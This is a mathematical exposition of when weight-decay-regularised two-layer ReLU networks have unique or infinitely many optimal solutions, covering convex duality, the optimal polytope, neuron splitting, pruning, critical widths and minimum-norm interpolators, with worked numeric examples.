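If the loss is strictly convex in the outputs, as the squared error is, all optimal solutions of the convex problem have the same model fit. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) bases its description of the optimal set on this fact.

Suppose two optimal solutions had different outputs on the training data. Their average, taken vector by vector, stays within the cones because the cones are convex, and its outputs are the averages of the two sets of outputs. Because the loss is strictly convex, the loss of this average is lower than the average of the two losses. By the triangle inequality, its penalty is at most the average of the two penalties. The average would therefore have a lower objective than the two optimal solutions, which is impossible.

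Every optimal network with m ≥ m* corresponds to an optimal convex solution with the same outputs, so all such networks produce the same outputs on the training inputs, though their outputs can differ on other inputs.

Optimal solutions can have different fits if either condition fails. In the example with inputs 1 and −1, a one-neuron network is too narrow, and it has two optimal solutions, one with outputs 0.9 and 0 and the other with outputs 0 and 0.9. The absolute error |f − 1| is convex but not strictly convex. With this loss, one training example and β = 1, the one-neuron objective is (1 − p) + p = 1 for every output p between 0 and 1, so all these outputs are optimal.

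All optimal networks make the same predictions on the training data, so they have the same training loss. Since they also have the same objective value, they must have the same sum of squared weights, as Mishkin and Pilanci point out. When several orbits contain optimal networks, weight decay therefore does not favour one over another, whatever its strength.

### Which directions an optimal network can use

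The convex problem has a companion, its dual, with one unknown number ν_j for each training example. For the squared error, the dual problem is to find the point (ν_1, …, ν_n) closest to the targets, subject to

|Σ ν_j·max(0, u·x_j)| ≤ β for every vector u of length 1.

At the solution, ν_j is the residual y_j − f_j, the part of the target that the optimal network leaves unexplained.

The constraint means that adding a tiny neuron cannot improve an optimal network. Suppose we add a neuron with direction u and ‖u_i‖ = ε, and choose the better sign for its outgoing weight. This lowers the loss by about ε times the left-hand side and raises the penalty by βε, so it would improve the network if the left-hand side were above β. For a neuron that the optimal network already uses, the sum must be exactly β if its outgoing weight is positive and −β if it is negative. Otherwise, making the neuron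 slightly larger or smaller would improve the network.

The dual also gives the exact weight decay strength at which the network's outputs all become zero. If the targets satisfy the constraint, they are already the closest point, so the residuals equal the targets and every output is zero. For the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, 0.5), the sum in the constraint is 5 for u = 1 and 0.5 for u = −1. The larger sum matches the threshold of 5 found earlier.

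Each pattern and sign has at most one usable direction. Within a cone, the sum is linear in u, so if two different unit vectors in the same cone both gave the value β, their midpoint would too. But the midpoint would have length less than 1, and scaling it up to length 1 would raise the value above β, which the constraint forbids. The same argument applies to −β.

### The optimal polytope

Let p̄_k and q̄_k be the usable directions, each of length 1, for the patterns that have them. An optimal solution can differ from another only in how much of each direction it uses:

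p_k = a_k·p̄_k and q_k = b_k·q̄_k, with a_k ≥ 0 and b_k ≥ 0.

The amounts a_k and b_k must produce the unique optimal fit at all n training inputs. Mishkin and Pilanci proved the converse, that any non-negative amounts that produce this fit are optimal. Kim and colleagues showed explicitly how the dual solution determines the directions, and called the resulting set the optimal polytope.

To see why any such choice is optimal, multiply the output at each training input by ν_j and add up the results. Each unit of any usable direction contributes exactly β, so

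β·Σ (a_k + b_k) = Σ ν_j·f_j.

The right-hand side depends only on the fit, which is fixed, so the total amount and therefore the penalty are the same for every choice.

The amounts satisfy n linear equations and cannot be negative, and their total is fixed. The set of solutions is therefore a polytope, a bounded convex shape with flat sides, such as a point, a line segment or a polygon. If it contains two points, it contains the whole segment between them, so the convex problem has either one solution or infinitely many.

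The polytope becomes curved when expressed in the network's own weights, because a neuron's weights are proportional to the square root of its amount. The number of neurons limits which points of the polytope a network can represent, so a narrow network may represent only finitely many even when the polytope contains infinitely many.

### When the solution is unique

For each direction that has a positive amount in at least one optimal solution, the outputs on the n training inputs form a vector of n numbers. Mishkin and Pilanci prove that the convex problem has a unique solution if and only if these vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

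The optimal solution is unique if the directions' output vectors are linearly independent, because only one set of amounts can then produce the optimal fit. If the vectors are dependent, averaging suitable optimal solutions gives one in which all the amounts are positive. The amounts can then be changed slightly without changing the outputs or making any amount negative, which gives another optimal solution. At most n vectors of n numbers can be independent, so the solution is never unique if more than n directions appear.

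When the convex solution is unique, the optimal network is unique up to permutation and splitting. The network can also be unique in this sense when the convex solution is not, if a neuron's kink lies exactly on a training input. The neuron's vector then lies on the boundary between two cones, so the convex problem can divide it between two patterns in infinitely many ways. These solutions correspond to different ways of splitting the same neuron.

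The condition is hard to check in advance because it depends on the dual solution. Mishkin and Pilanci give a simpler guarantee for a convex problem restricted to K chosen patterns, with d inputs drawn from a continuous distribution. If each pattern is on for at least K·d training examples and no pattern has usable directions of both signs, then with probability 1 the solution is unique up to permutation and splitting. With 10 patterns and 5 inputs, each pattern must be on for at least 50 examples, so the guarantee helps only when examples far outnumber inputs.

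*A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives similar conditions for networks with infinitely many neurons. A solution with finitely many active neurons is unique if the dual constraint is tight only at those neurons and their outputs on the data are linearly independent.

### Two data points with infinitely many optimal networks

Kim and colleagues illustrate the theory with two data points, which have inputs −√3 and √3 and share the target 1. They penalise the bias and set β = 0.1. With the constant 1 appended, the inputs become (−√3, 1) and (√3, 1), and there are four activation patterns: both inputs on, only the left, only the right, or neither.

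Three directions of length 1 turn out to matter. The first entry is the input weight and the second is the bias.

| Direction | Output at −√3 | Output at √3 | Dual constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | ν_1 + ν_2 ≤ 0.1 |
| (√3/2, ½) | 0 | 2 | 2ν_2 ≤ 0.1 |
| (−√3/2, ½) | 2 | 0 | 2ν_1 ≤ 0.1 |

The last two constraints require ν_1 and ν_2 each to be at most 0.05, and the closest such point to the targets (1, 1) is (0.05, 0.05). This point also satisfies the first constraint, and no other direction violates the limit at this point. With both inputs on, the sum is 0.1 times the bias, which is at most 0.1. With only the right input on, the sum is 0.05·(√3a + b) for a direction (a, b), which has a maximum of 0.1 at (√3/2, ½). By symmetry, the maximum is the same with only the left input on.

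The residuals are therefore 0.05, and every optimal network with at least one neuron outputs 0.95 at both points. All three directions reach the limit exactly, so they are all usable. Neurons with negative outgoing weights are not usable, because the residuals are positive and so the sum can never be −0.1.

Let a_1, a_2 and a_3 be the amounts of the three directions, in the order of the table. They must satisfy

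a_1 + 2a_3 = 0.95 and a_1 + 2a_2 = 0.95.

Therefore a_2 and a_3 are equal. If t is their common value, then a_1 = 0.95 − 2t, where t can be anything from 0 to 0.475, so the optimal polytope is a line segment.

The total amount is (0.95 − 2t) + 2t = 0.95 everywhere on the segment, so the penalty is 0.095. The training loss is ½·(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.0025, so the objective is 0.0975. The linear-independence condition fails because the outputs (0, 2) and (2, 0) add up to twice (1, 1).

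| t | Amount of (0, 1) | Amount of each sloping direction | Neurons needed | Sum of squared weights | Sum of fourth powers of the lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.805 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.765 |
| 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.602 |
| 0.475 | 0 | 0.475 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.903 |

At t = 0, the network has a single neuron with input weight 0, and its bias and outgoing weight are both √0.95, or about 0.975. At t = 0.475, it has two neurons with input weights of about 0.597 and −0.597, each with a bias of about 0.345 and an outgoing weight of about 0.689. The first network's output is constant and the second's dips between the data points, but both have the same weight decay penalty.

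The last column is the sum of ‖w_i‖⁴ + v_i⁴ over all neurons. Mishkin and Pilanci use this sum as a second criterion for choosing among optimal networks. Exactly one choice of amounts minimises it among those with no neurons left to merge. In this example, that choice divides the total equally among the three directions. Adding a small penalty on the squared lengths ‖p_k‖² and ‖q_k‖² to the convex problem also makes its solution unique, and that solution approaches the same choice as the penalty shrinks to zero.

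The tie depends on the exact position of the points. If they were at −2 and 2, the pair of sloping neurons could produce the same outputs as the constant neuron with about 11 per cent less total length, so an optimal network could use only the sloping directions. If they were at −1.5 and 1.5, the pair would need about 11 per cent more, so an optimal network could use only the constant neuron. The convex solution would be unique in both cases.

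### The number of patterns

The convex problem can be enormous, because it has two vectors for every activation pattern. Let r be the rank of the data, the number of linearly independent directions that the training inputs span. Pilanci and Ergen cite the classical bound

K ≤ 2·[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)],

where C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1. It gives 4 for the two-point example and 6 for the three-input example, which are the exact numbers. For 100 training examples, it is 200 at rank 2, about 7.9 million at rank 5 and about 3.8 trillion at rank 10. If the rank equals the number of examples, it is 2^n, and every subset of the inputs can occur.

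Standard solvers need on the order of d³r³(n/r)^(3r) operations for d inputs. For a fixed rank r, this grows only polynomially with the number of training examples n. The best earlier exact method searched over all patterns of all neurons, which took time exponential in the width. The number of operations still grows exponentially with the rank, and Pilanci and Ergen note that no algorithm can avoid this unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

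In practice, researchers usually solve the problem for only a sample of the patterns, which they find by drawing random vectors u and recording which training inputs each one switches on. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) takes this approach and cites a result that the sampled problem keeps the same optimal solution under mild conditions. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) instead assumes that most weights are zero, which greatly reduces the number of possible patterns and makes exact solutions feasible for large data sets.

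A sample of patterns that is good enough to find one optimal network can still miss others. If we leave out the pattern in which only the left input is on, the optimal value of the two-point problem is still 0.0975. But the sloping neuron on the right no longer has a matching neuron, so the problem has only one solution, the constant network, instead of infinitely many.

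## How the number of neurons decides between finitely and infinitely many solutions

With weight decay, two different optimal networks can still compute the same function. They may contain the same neurons in a different order, or one may have several small neurons where the other has a single larger one. Reordering gives only finitely many alternatives. Splitting a neuron gives infinitely many, but it requires an unused neuron, so the number of optimal networks depends on the width.

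### Permutation and splitting

Permuting the neurons changes neither the output nor the sum of squared weights. If k of a network's m neurons are non-zero and no two of these are identical, they have m!/(m − k)! different arrangements. Two non-zero neurons in a network of width 3 have six arrangements, and ten in a network of width 10 have 3,628,800.

To split a balanced neuron with weights w and v, choose non-negative shares c_1, …, c_k that add up to 1 and multiply both weights of the i-th copy by √c_i, as in Rügamer's analysis. By positive homogeneity, this copy contributes

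√c_i·v·max(0, √c_i·w·x) = c_i·v·max(0, w·x),

so the group contributes v·max(0, w·x), as the original neuron did. The group's squared weights add up to

Σ c_i·(‖w‖² + v²) = ‖w‖² + v²,

so the penalty is the same too. The shares can vary continuously, which gives a continuum of networks with the same objective, whatever the value of β.

The square roots keep the sum of squared weights the same when a neuron is split. If we split a neuron with w = v = 1 into two neurons that each have w = 1 and v = ½, the function stays the same, but the sum rises from 2 to 2.5. Setting w = v = 1/√2 in both neurons brings it back to 2.

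### Two neurons and one data point

The data point (1, 1) with β = 0.1 shows the whole continuum. Let p_i = v_i·max(0, w_i) be the output of neuron i at x = 1, and let p = p_1 + p_2. Each neuron's penalty is at least β|p_i|, so the objective is at least

½(p − 1)² + β(|p_1| + |p_2|) ≥ ½(p − 1)² + βp.

The right-hand side has its minimum, 0.095, at p = 0.9. A network attains this value only if both neurons are balanced and neither output is negative. The optimal networks are therefore exactly those with

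w_1² + w_2² = 0.9 and v_i = w_i ≥ 0,

which form the quarter circle described earlier. At its ends, (w_1, w_2) is (0.949, 0) or (0, 0.949), the two orderings of the one-neuron solution. In the middle, both weights are 0.671.

The straight line between the two ends leaves the optimal set. Halfway along it, every weight is 0.474, the output is only 0.45, and the objective is 0.196, about twice the minimum.

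Training can produce networks with many neurons but only a few distinct directions among them. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (2025) describes experiments on networks with 100 hidden neurons and weight decay. The neurons with negative outgoing weights always shrank to zero. In 15 runs with small initial weights, the remaining neurons ended up pointing in one, two or three directions. The average number of directions fell from 2.6 to 1.4 as the initial weights were scaled down by a factor of four.

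### A rarer tie between networks with the same function

Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers often compare networks by the inner products between their hidden activations for each pair of inputs. Splitting a neuron does not change these inner products, because each new neuron contributes c_i times the original neuron's share. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* proves that, under certain conditions, all minimum-norm networks for a given function have the same inner products, at every sufficiently large width. Without the minimum-norm requirement, a wide network can contain extra neurons that cancel each other in the output but still greatly change the inner products.

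One of the conditions is linear independence of the incoming weight vectors (for a network with one output). If it fails, a third tie can appear. Take three directions that add up to zero:

b_1 = (1, 0), b_2 = (−½, √3/2) and b_3 = (−½, −√3/2).

Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z,

Σ max(0, b_i·x) − Σ max(0, −b_i·x) = Σ b_i·x = 0.

Three neurons along these directions therefore compute the same function as three neurons pointing the opposite way, with the same weight decay penalty. Permuting or splitting neurons does not turn one network into the other. Both networks are optimal if the training inputs are b_1, b_2 and b_3, all targets are 1, β = 0.1, and every neuron has |v_i|‖w_i‖ = 0.9.

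Rügamer's conclusion that an optimal network without superfluous neurons is unique up to the order of its neurons therefore needs an extra condition. In a network without biases, it is enough for the incoming weight vectors to be linearly independent.

### Pruning to a minimal network

Merging neurons that point in the same direction undoes a split. Neurons that point in different directions can also be redundant, if their contributions on the training inputs are linearly dependent. Mishkin and Pilanci use this dependence to remove neurons from an optimal network without losing optimality:

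1. Write each neuron's contributions to the n training outputs as a vector, and find numbers s_i, not all zero, for which the sum of s_i times these vectors is zero.
2. Divide all the s_i by the one with the largest absolute value, so that this one becomes 1 and the rest lie between −1 and 1.
3. Multiply each neuron's contribution by 1 − s_i, which means multiplying its incoming and outgoing weights by √(1 − s_i).

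The neuron with s_i = 1 disappears. The model fit doesn't change, and neither does the penalty, because it is the same for all optimal ways of producing that fit. Repeating the steps until the remaining output vectors are linearly independent gives a minimal network, meaning that no optimal network uses only some of its directions. Mishkin and Pilanci prove that minimal networks correspond to the corners of the optimal polytope. A minimal network has at most n neurons because its output vectors are linearly independent.

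In the two-point example from the previous section, one optimal network has 0.55 units of the constant neuron and 0.2 units of each sloping neuron. Their contributions at the two data points are (0.55, 0.55), (0, 0.4) and (0.4, 0). Pruning removes both sloping neurons at once and raises the constant neuron to 0.95. If we instead scale the s_i so that the constant neuron's s_i is 1, each sloping neuron's s_i is −1.375. Pruning then removes the constant neuron and raises each sloping neuron to 0.475.

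Both results are minimal, but one has a single neuron and the other has two, so a minimal network is not always the smallest optimal one. Pruning can also change the function between the data points, because it preserves only the model fit.

Mishkin and Pilanci also tested pruning on binary classification tasks from the UCI repository and CIFAR-10. Once a network was minimal, they continued with an approximate version that removes a neuron and adjusts the others by least squares. This kept test accuracy higher than removing neurons at random or removing those with the smallest weights or gradients. On two of the UCI data sets, pruning improved test accuracy.

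### The critical widths

The critical widths m* and M* are the smallest and largest numbers of neurons in a minimal network. In the two-point example, they are 1 and 2. Kim and colleagues point out that a computer can find them by checking, for each set of up to n usable directions, whether the directions' outputs are independent and can produce the optimal fit. This is practical only for small problems, because 30 usable directions have more than 155 million subsets of size 15.

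Kim and colleagues prove the theorem below for strictly convex losses, assuming the zero network is not optimal. A solution is isolated if no continuous path of optimal networks joins it to another solution. A set of solutions is connected if such a path joins every two of its members.

| Width | Optimal networks |
|---|---|
| m = m* | Finitely many |
| m ≥ m* + 1 | Infinitely many, because some form a continuum |
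| m = M* | At least one is isolated |
| m ≥ M* + 1 | None is isolated, and a path joins each one to all its reorderings |
| m ≥ min(m* + M*, n + 1) | All belong to one connected set |

They also state that the optimal set is disconnected at m = M*. The one exception is when m* = M* = 1. There is then only one optimal network of width 1, so the optimal set is a single point, which is connected. The one-neuron network trained on the data point (1, 1) is an example.

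### Why there are finitely many solutions up to m*

Suppose two optimal networks of width m* use the same directions in different amounts. Moving along the line through these two sets of amounts keeps the network optimal until one amount reaches zero. The result would be an optimal network with fewer than m* neurons, which is impossible. Each set of directions therefore allows at most one choice of amounts. Since there are finitely many sets and orderings, there are finitely many optimal networks of width m*.

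A similar argument shows that, with squared error, networks with fewer than m* neurons, which the theorem leaves out, have only finitely many optimal solutions. If such a network had infinitely many, moving along a line of them would lead to one with an unused neuron. Giving this neuron small weights could not lower the objective, so the network would satisfy the dual constraint and be optimal for the convex problem. This is a contradiction, because an optimal solution to the convex problem needs at least m* neurons.

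At width m* + 1, a smallest optimal network has one unused neuron, so one of the others can be split in two. With squared error, a network therefore has infinitely many optimal solutions exactly when it has more than m* neurons, unless the zero network is optimal.

The same reasoning gives the dimension of the set of optimal networks. In an optimal network, the directions and the m amounts determine all the weights. If the neurons' outputs on the training data span r dimensions, matching the optimal fit imposes r independent conditions on the amounts, which leaves m − r dimensions. Pruning such a network leaves at most r neurons, so r is at least m* and the dimension is at most m − m*. Splitting neurons in a smallest optimal network gives r = m*, so the optimal set has dimension m − m*.

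### How the solutions join up

A minimal network with M* neurons is isolated at width M*. It has no unused neuron that could add a new direction, and because the outputs of its existing neurons are linearly independent, their contributions can't change without changing the network's output.

If an optimal network has more than M* neurons, one can always be freed. When all of them are in use, either two point in the same direction and can be merged, or the neurons' outputs are linearly dependent and one neuron can be pruned. Two neurons A and B can then swap places. A moves to the free place by gradual splitting, B moves to A's old place, and A moves to B's old place. The network remains optimal throughout.

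To connect two arbitrary optimal networks, Kim and colleagues first prune each to a minimal network, which has at most M* neurons. They then gradually blend each minimal network into a smallest one, which needs at most M* + m* neurons. Blending the two smallest networks needs at most 2m* neurons.

If m* + M* is greater than n + 1, Kim and colleagues use a different path, which never needs more than n + 1 neurons. They bring in the second network's neurons a few at a time, reduce the first network's neurons to keep the fit constant, and prune before continuing. The total amount of the first network's neurons falls in every round.

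According to Kim and colleagues, Nguyen proved in 2021 that, without regularisation, the optimal set is connected at width n + 1. That proof sets a neuron's outgoing weight to zero and changes its incoming weights freely. Weight decay rules this out because each neuron in an optimal network must have incoming and outgoing weights of equal norm.

Kim and colleagues combine their connectedness theorem with earlier work by Haeffele and Vidal to show that, in networks with at least n + 1 neurons, a continuous path runs from any parameter setting to any chosen optimal network, and the regularised objective never rises along it. Gradient descent does not necessarily follow such a path.

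### Widths 1, 2 and 3 in the two-point example

The two-point example has m* = 1, M* = 2 and n = 2, so its optimal set should be connected from width 3.

At width 1, the constant neuron is the only optimal network.

At width 2, the optimal set under weight decay consists of a quarter circle and two isolated points. The networks on the quarter circle split the constant neuron in two. The isolated points contain the pair of sloping neurons in its two possible orders, and they compute a different function from the networks on the quarter circle.

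At width 3, the third neuron connects everything:

- The constant neuron can split among three places, which gives a curved triangle of networks.
- The two sloping neurons can occupy three places in six ways. Moving one of them gradually to the free place leads from one arrangement to another, and six such moves form a closed loop.
- Six further curves join the corners of the triangle to the corners of the loop. Along each curve, the constant neuron shrinks while the two sloping neurons grow, so the function changes continuously from the constant to the one that dips between the data points.

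The triangle has two dimensions, in agreement with the formula m − m* = 3 − 1.

### The exact solution for a single input

Eshima and Yamada write out the optimal set for networks with a single input and no bias, trained with squared error on inputs on both sides of zero. Neurons with positive w_i act only on positive inputs, and neurons with negative w_i only on negative ones. Let A and B be the best slopes for the two sides without weight decay, neither of them zero. In a network with at least two neurons, the unregularised optimal solutions are all the settings with

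Σ w_i·v_i = A over the neurons with w_i > 0, and Σ w_i·v_i = B over those with w_i < 0.

With weight decay, soft thresholding shrinks the slopes to A_β and B_β. If neither is zero, the optimal solutions satisfy

Σ w_i² = |A_β| over the neurons with w_i > 0, and Σ w_i² = |B_β| over those with w_i < 0.

Each v_i then equals w_i or −w_i, depending on the sign of the slope, and unused neurons have zero weights.

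Without weight decay, the 2m weights satisfy two equations, so the set of optimal solutions has 2m − 2 dimensions. With weight decay, the incoming weights determine the outgoing ones, so only m weights are free. These satisfy two equations, which leaves m − 2 dimensions. This again equals m − m*, because m* = 2, with one neuron for each side.

Weight decay removes m dimensions from the set of solutions, one for each neuron's rescaling. Rescaling a neuron does not change the product w_i·v_i, so we can describe an unregularised solution by m products and m scaling factors. The two equations restrict only the products, leaving them m − 2 dimensions. Weight decay fixes all m scaling factors.

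Weight decay also bounds the remaining dimensions. Without it, the solutions extend to infinity even if every neuron is balanced, because neurons can cancel each other. For example, products of 100 and −99 on the same side add up to a slope of 1, but their penalty is 199β, while a single product of 1 has a penalty of β. Weight decay therefore rules out such cancellation, and all its optimal solutions lie at the same distance from the origin, with a sum of squared weights of 2(|A_β| + |B_β|).

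Eshima and Yamada let the penalty and the output scale vary with the width m, and state the dimensions for large enough m. With fixed data and a fixed penalty, two neurons are enough if the penalty leaves both slopes non-zero.

For the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, 0.5), the slopes are A = 1 and B = −0.5 without weight decay. The table shows what happens at any width m ≥ 2 as the penalty grows.

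| β | Non-zero slopes | Dimension of the optimal set | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2m − 2 | No |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | 2 | m − 2 | Yes |
| At least 0.5 but below 5 | 1 | m − 1 | Yes |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0 (only the zero network) | Yes |

A stronger penalty can therefore increase the dimension of the tie. Once the slope for negative inputs becomes zero, m* drops from 2 to 1, and the neuron previously needed for negative inputs can help produce the slope for positive inputs.

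When both slopes are non-zero, the optimal set is connected at width 3 and above, with or without weight decay. At width 2, it has two separate parts in both cases, one for each order of the neurons. Each part is an infinite surface without weight decay and a single point with β = 0.1, where the neurons' incoming weights are 0.990 and −0.632.

In the three-point example, where m* = M* = 2 and n = 3, the general theorem guarantees a connected set of optimal networks only from width 4. The set is already connected at a smaller width because all optimal networks come from a single one by permuting and splitting neurons, so one free neuron is enough to join them.

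### Networks with a single neuron

The optimal set at width 1 is not empty, although Eshima and Yamada state that it is, both without a penalty and with one weak enough to leave both slopes non-zero. Their two equations describe networks that reach the lowest objective possible at larger widths. A one-neuron network can't satisfy both equations, because it can act on only one side of zero. The lowest objective at width 1 is therefore higher, but some one-neuron network still attains it and is by definition a minimiser.

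In the three-point example, the best single neuron fits the two positive inputs and outputs zero at x = −1. Without weight decay, its loss is 0.125, and every setting with w·v = 1 and w > 0 is optimal. With β = 0.1, the only optimal solution is w = v = 0.990, with an objective of 0.224. Fitting the negative input instead would give an objective of 2.545.

In general, the neuron fits the side where it lowers the objective more. If the two sides tie exactly, there are two optimal solutions with weight decay. So even at width 1, there are infinitely many optimal networks without weight decay, but only one or two with it.

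## Whether the learned function is unique

With a strictly convex loss, all optimal networks of sufficient width give the same outputs at the training inputs, but their outputs can differ elsewhere. In the two-point example, the network with one constant neuron and the network with two sloping neurons both minimise the training objective. The first outputs 0.95 at every x. The second also outputs 0.95 at both training inputs, −√3 and √3, but it outputs 0.475 at x = 0 and 2.29 at x = 5.

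Most research on this question concerns the limit of very weak weight decay, where the network fits the data exactly. A minimum-norm interpolator is a network that does so with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Its penalty is half that sum, which equals Σ|v_i|‖w_i‖ when every neuron is balanced. The network can have any number of neurons.

Whether the learned function is unique depends on the number of inputs, whether the biases are penalised, and whether the output includes a free (unpenalised) linear term a·x + c. This term is also called a free skip connection because it links the input directly to the output.

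### One input and unpenalised biases

With a single input, the neuron v·max(0, wx + b) has its kink at x = −b/w, where the output's slope changes by v|w|. If the bias carries no penalty, the penalty on a balanced neuron is |v||w|, the size of that change. If the network also has an unpenalised linear term, the penalty on a function is therefore the total amount by which its slope changes, wherever the kinks are. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) established this link between the weights and the slope.

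Take the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The lines joining neighbouring points have slopes 0, 1 and 2. Any interpolator has an average slope of 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two, so its slope must change by at least 2 in total. At least two functions achieve this minimum:

- The function that joins the points with straight lines has a kink at x = 1 and another at x = 2, each of size 1.
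- The function 2·max(0, x − 1.5) has a single kink of size 2.

At x = 1.5, the first function is 0.5 and the second is 0. Any other interpolator whose slope rises from 0 to 2 without falling also has a penalty of 2, and it can have any number of kinks. All these functions are zero to the left of x = 1, so a network can represent them without the linear term, and the tie exists whether or not the term is included.

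Nakhleh and Nowak credit Hanin and, separately, Debarre and colleagues with a full description of the tied functions. Functions can tie only if the data bend the same way at two or more neighbouring points. Every minimum-norm interpolator is a straight line between a point where the data bend upwards and a neighbour where they bend downwards.

### Penalised biases and a free linear term

If the bias carries a penalty too, a balanced neuron costs |v|√(w² + b²). For a kink at position p, this equals

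√(1 + p²)·|v||w|,

so a kink of a given size costs more the further it is from zero.

This breaks the tie in the four-point example. The kinks in every tied function have a total size of 2 and a size-weighted average position of 1.5. Because √(1 + p²) is strictly convex in p, a single kink at the average position has a smaller penalty than several kinks spread around it. The penalty is 2·√3.25, or 3.606, for the single kink and √2 + √5, or 3.650, for the kinks at 1 and 2. The difference is only about 1 per cent, but it makes 2·max(0, x − 1.5) the only optimal function.

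The same argument works in the gap between any two neighbouring training inputs. If a function has two kinks there that bend it in the same direction, replacing them with one kink of their combined size at their weighted average position leaves the function unchanged outside the gap and lowers the weight decay penalty. Two optimal functions also can't have kinks that bend in the same direction at different positions in the same gap, because their average would also be optimal and would contain both kinks.

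The free linear term matters because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Reversing a neuron, so that it is active on the other side of its kink, changes the output only by a linear function, which the free term can cancel without adding to the penalty. The penalty then depends only on the positions and sizes of the kinks. Without the free term, two neurons that face opposite ways can't always merge, because the leftover linear function adds to the penalty. In the two-point example, a free linear term would produce the constant function with zero penalty, and the tie with the two sloping neurons would disappear.

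According to Kim and colleagues, Boursier and Flammarion proved in 2023 that the minimum-norm interpolator is a unique function when the network has one input, penalised biases and a free linear term. Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, describe the same interpolators only as "generically unique", which would allow exceptions for special data. They also note that a later version of Boursier and Flammarion's paper corrects one of its theorems.

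### Five points without the linear term

Kim and colleagues show that uniqueness can fail if we remove the free linear term and keep the penalty on the biases. They construct the data by working backwards from the dual problem. For any n ≥ 2, they place n inputs so that n + 1 directions meet the dual constraint with equality. Each direction gives a vector of n outputs, so these n + 1 vectors are linearly dependent. If the targets are a combination of all these vectors with positive weights, there are infinitely many minimum-norm interpolators. The two-point example is the smallest case.

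Their example with five points has these inputs and targets, rounded:

| Input | −7.60 | −2.41 | −1.30 | −0.77 | 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20 | 20 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 94.6 |

One optimal network has three neurons, each with |v_i|‖w_i‖ = 20, so these products sum to 60. One neuron is constant, and the other two have kinks at −1.73 and −0.58. Shifting weight towards three other usable directions gives a continuum of interpolators with the same sum. Networks partway along the continuum have six neurons and five kinks. At the far end, the neuron with its kink at −1.73 is gone and five neurons remain.

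All these functions coincide to the right of x = 0.58, but to the left of the data the gaps between them grow without limit as x decreases. At x = −20, the three-neuron network outputs 20, while the network at the other end outputs about 36.

Kim and colleagues ran gradient descent on the five points with β = 0.1, using networks of 6 and 10 neurons. Different starting weights led to different optimal functions, although some runs got stuck in local minima.

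### More than one input

With two inputs, a tie can survive even with penalised biases and a free linear term. Kim and colleagues give an example with four points. The targets are 1 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and −1 at (0, 1) and (0, −1). If s and t are the two inputs, both

f(s, t) = 1 − 2|t| and f(s, t) = 2|s| − 1

fit the data. Each function uses two neurons with |v_i|‖w_i‖ = 2 and gets its constant from the free linear term, so each costs 4.

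To see that no interpolator costs less, add up a network's outputs at the two points with target 1 and subtract its outputs at the other two. The result must be 4 for any network that fits the data. The linear term contributes nothing to it, because its contributions cancel. A neuron with direction (a, b, c) of length 1, where c is the bias, contributes

max(|a|, |c|) − max(|b|, |c|)

per unit of cost, up to the sign of its outgoing weight. This lies between −1 and 1, so reaching 4 requires a cost of at least 4.

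Rotating either function by 90 degrees and reversing its sign gives the other, but their outputs differ greatly away from the data. The first outputs −1 at (1, 1) and 1 at (0, 0), while the second outputs 1 and −1. If the sign of the output decides between two classes, the two functions classify each of these points differently. Every weighted average of the two functions, such as |s| − |t|, also has a penalty of 4, so there are again infinitely many optimal functions.

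These four points are a rotated version of XOR, a problem in which opposite corners of a square belong to the same class. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* reports that gradient descent on XOR from random starting weights produced six different two-neuron networks, in two families that compute different functions. Those networks need not have minimal norm, but they show that ordinary training can also end at different functions on such data.

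Without biases, three points in the plane are enough for different functions to tie. Kim and colleagues use the directions b_1, b_2 and b_3 from the previous section as inputs, with targets 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. With a free linear term, two different functions fit these targets, each with an objective value of 1.

| Number of inputs | Biases | Free linear term | Minimum-norm function |
|---|---|---|---|
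| One | Unpenalised | With or without | Many can tie |
| One | Penalised | With | Unique |
| One | Penalised | Without | Many can tie |
| Two | Penalised | With | Many can tie |
| Two | None | With | Many can tie |

Kim and colleagues leave open which architecture would guarantee a unique function with more than one input.

### Several outputs

When a network has one output, several functions can tie for the minimum norm, but adding outputs can remove the tie. According to Kim and colleagues, Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024) extended the problem from one output to several, still with one input and unpenalised biases, and proved that the minimum-norm interpolator is almost surely unique.

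The four-point example suggests why. With several outputs, a neuron's slope change is a vector, and its penalty is the length of that vector. Suppose a second output has targets 0, 0, 1 and 1 at the same four inputs. If we join the points with straight lines, both outputs have kinks at x = 1 and x = 2, so they can share neurons. The slope changes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with a penalty of √2, for a total of about 2.83. If the first output instead has a single kink at 1.5 while the second keeps its kinks at 1 and 2, the three neurons have a total penalty of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The two shapes of the first output, which were tied before, now have different penalties.

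A unique function of this kind is not necessarily simple. Nakhleh and Nowak report that the multi-output problem always has a solution with at most n active neurons, but that this solution rarely has the fewest neurons possible.

### Powers between 0 and 1

Nakhleh and Nowak remove most ties by changing the penalty. For networks with one input, unpenalised biases, a free linear term and at least n neurons, they minimise

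Σ |w_i·v_i|^p, with 0 < p < 1,

among the networks that fit the data. This is a version of the path norm, so it leaves every neuron's scaling free, but it can still decide between functions.

In the four-point example, two kinks of size 1 have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 for every p. A single kink of size 2 has a penalty of 2^p, which is 1.41 at p = ½. A power below 1 penalises one large kink less than several small ones that add up to it, so the spread-out functions are no longer optimal.

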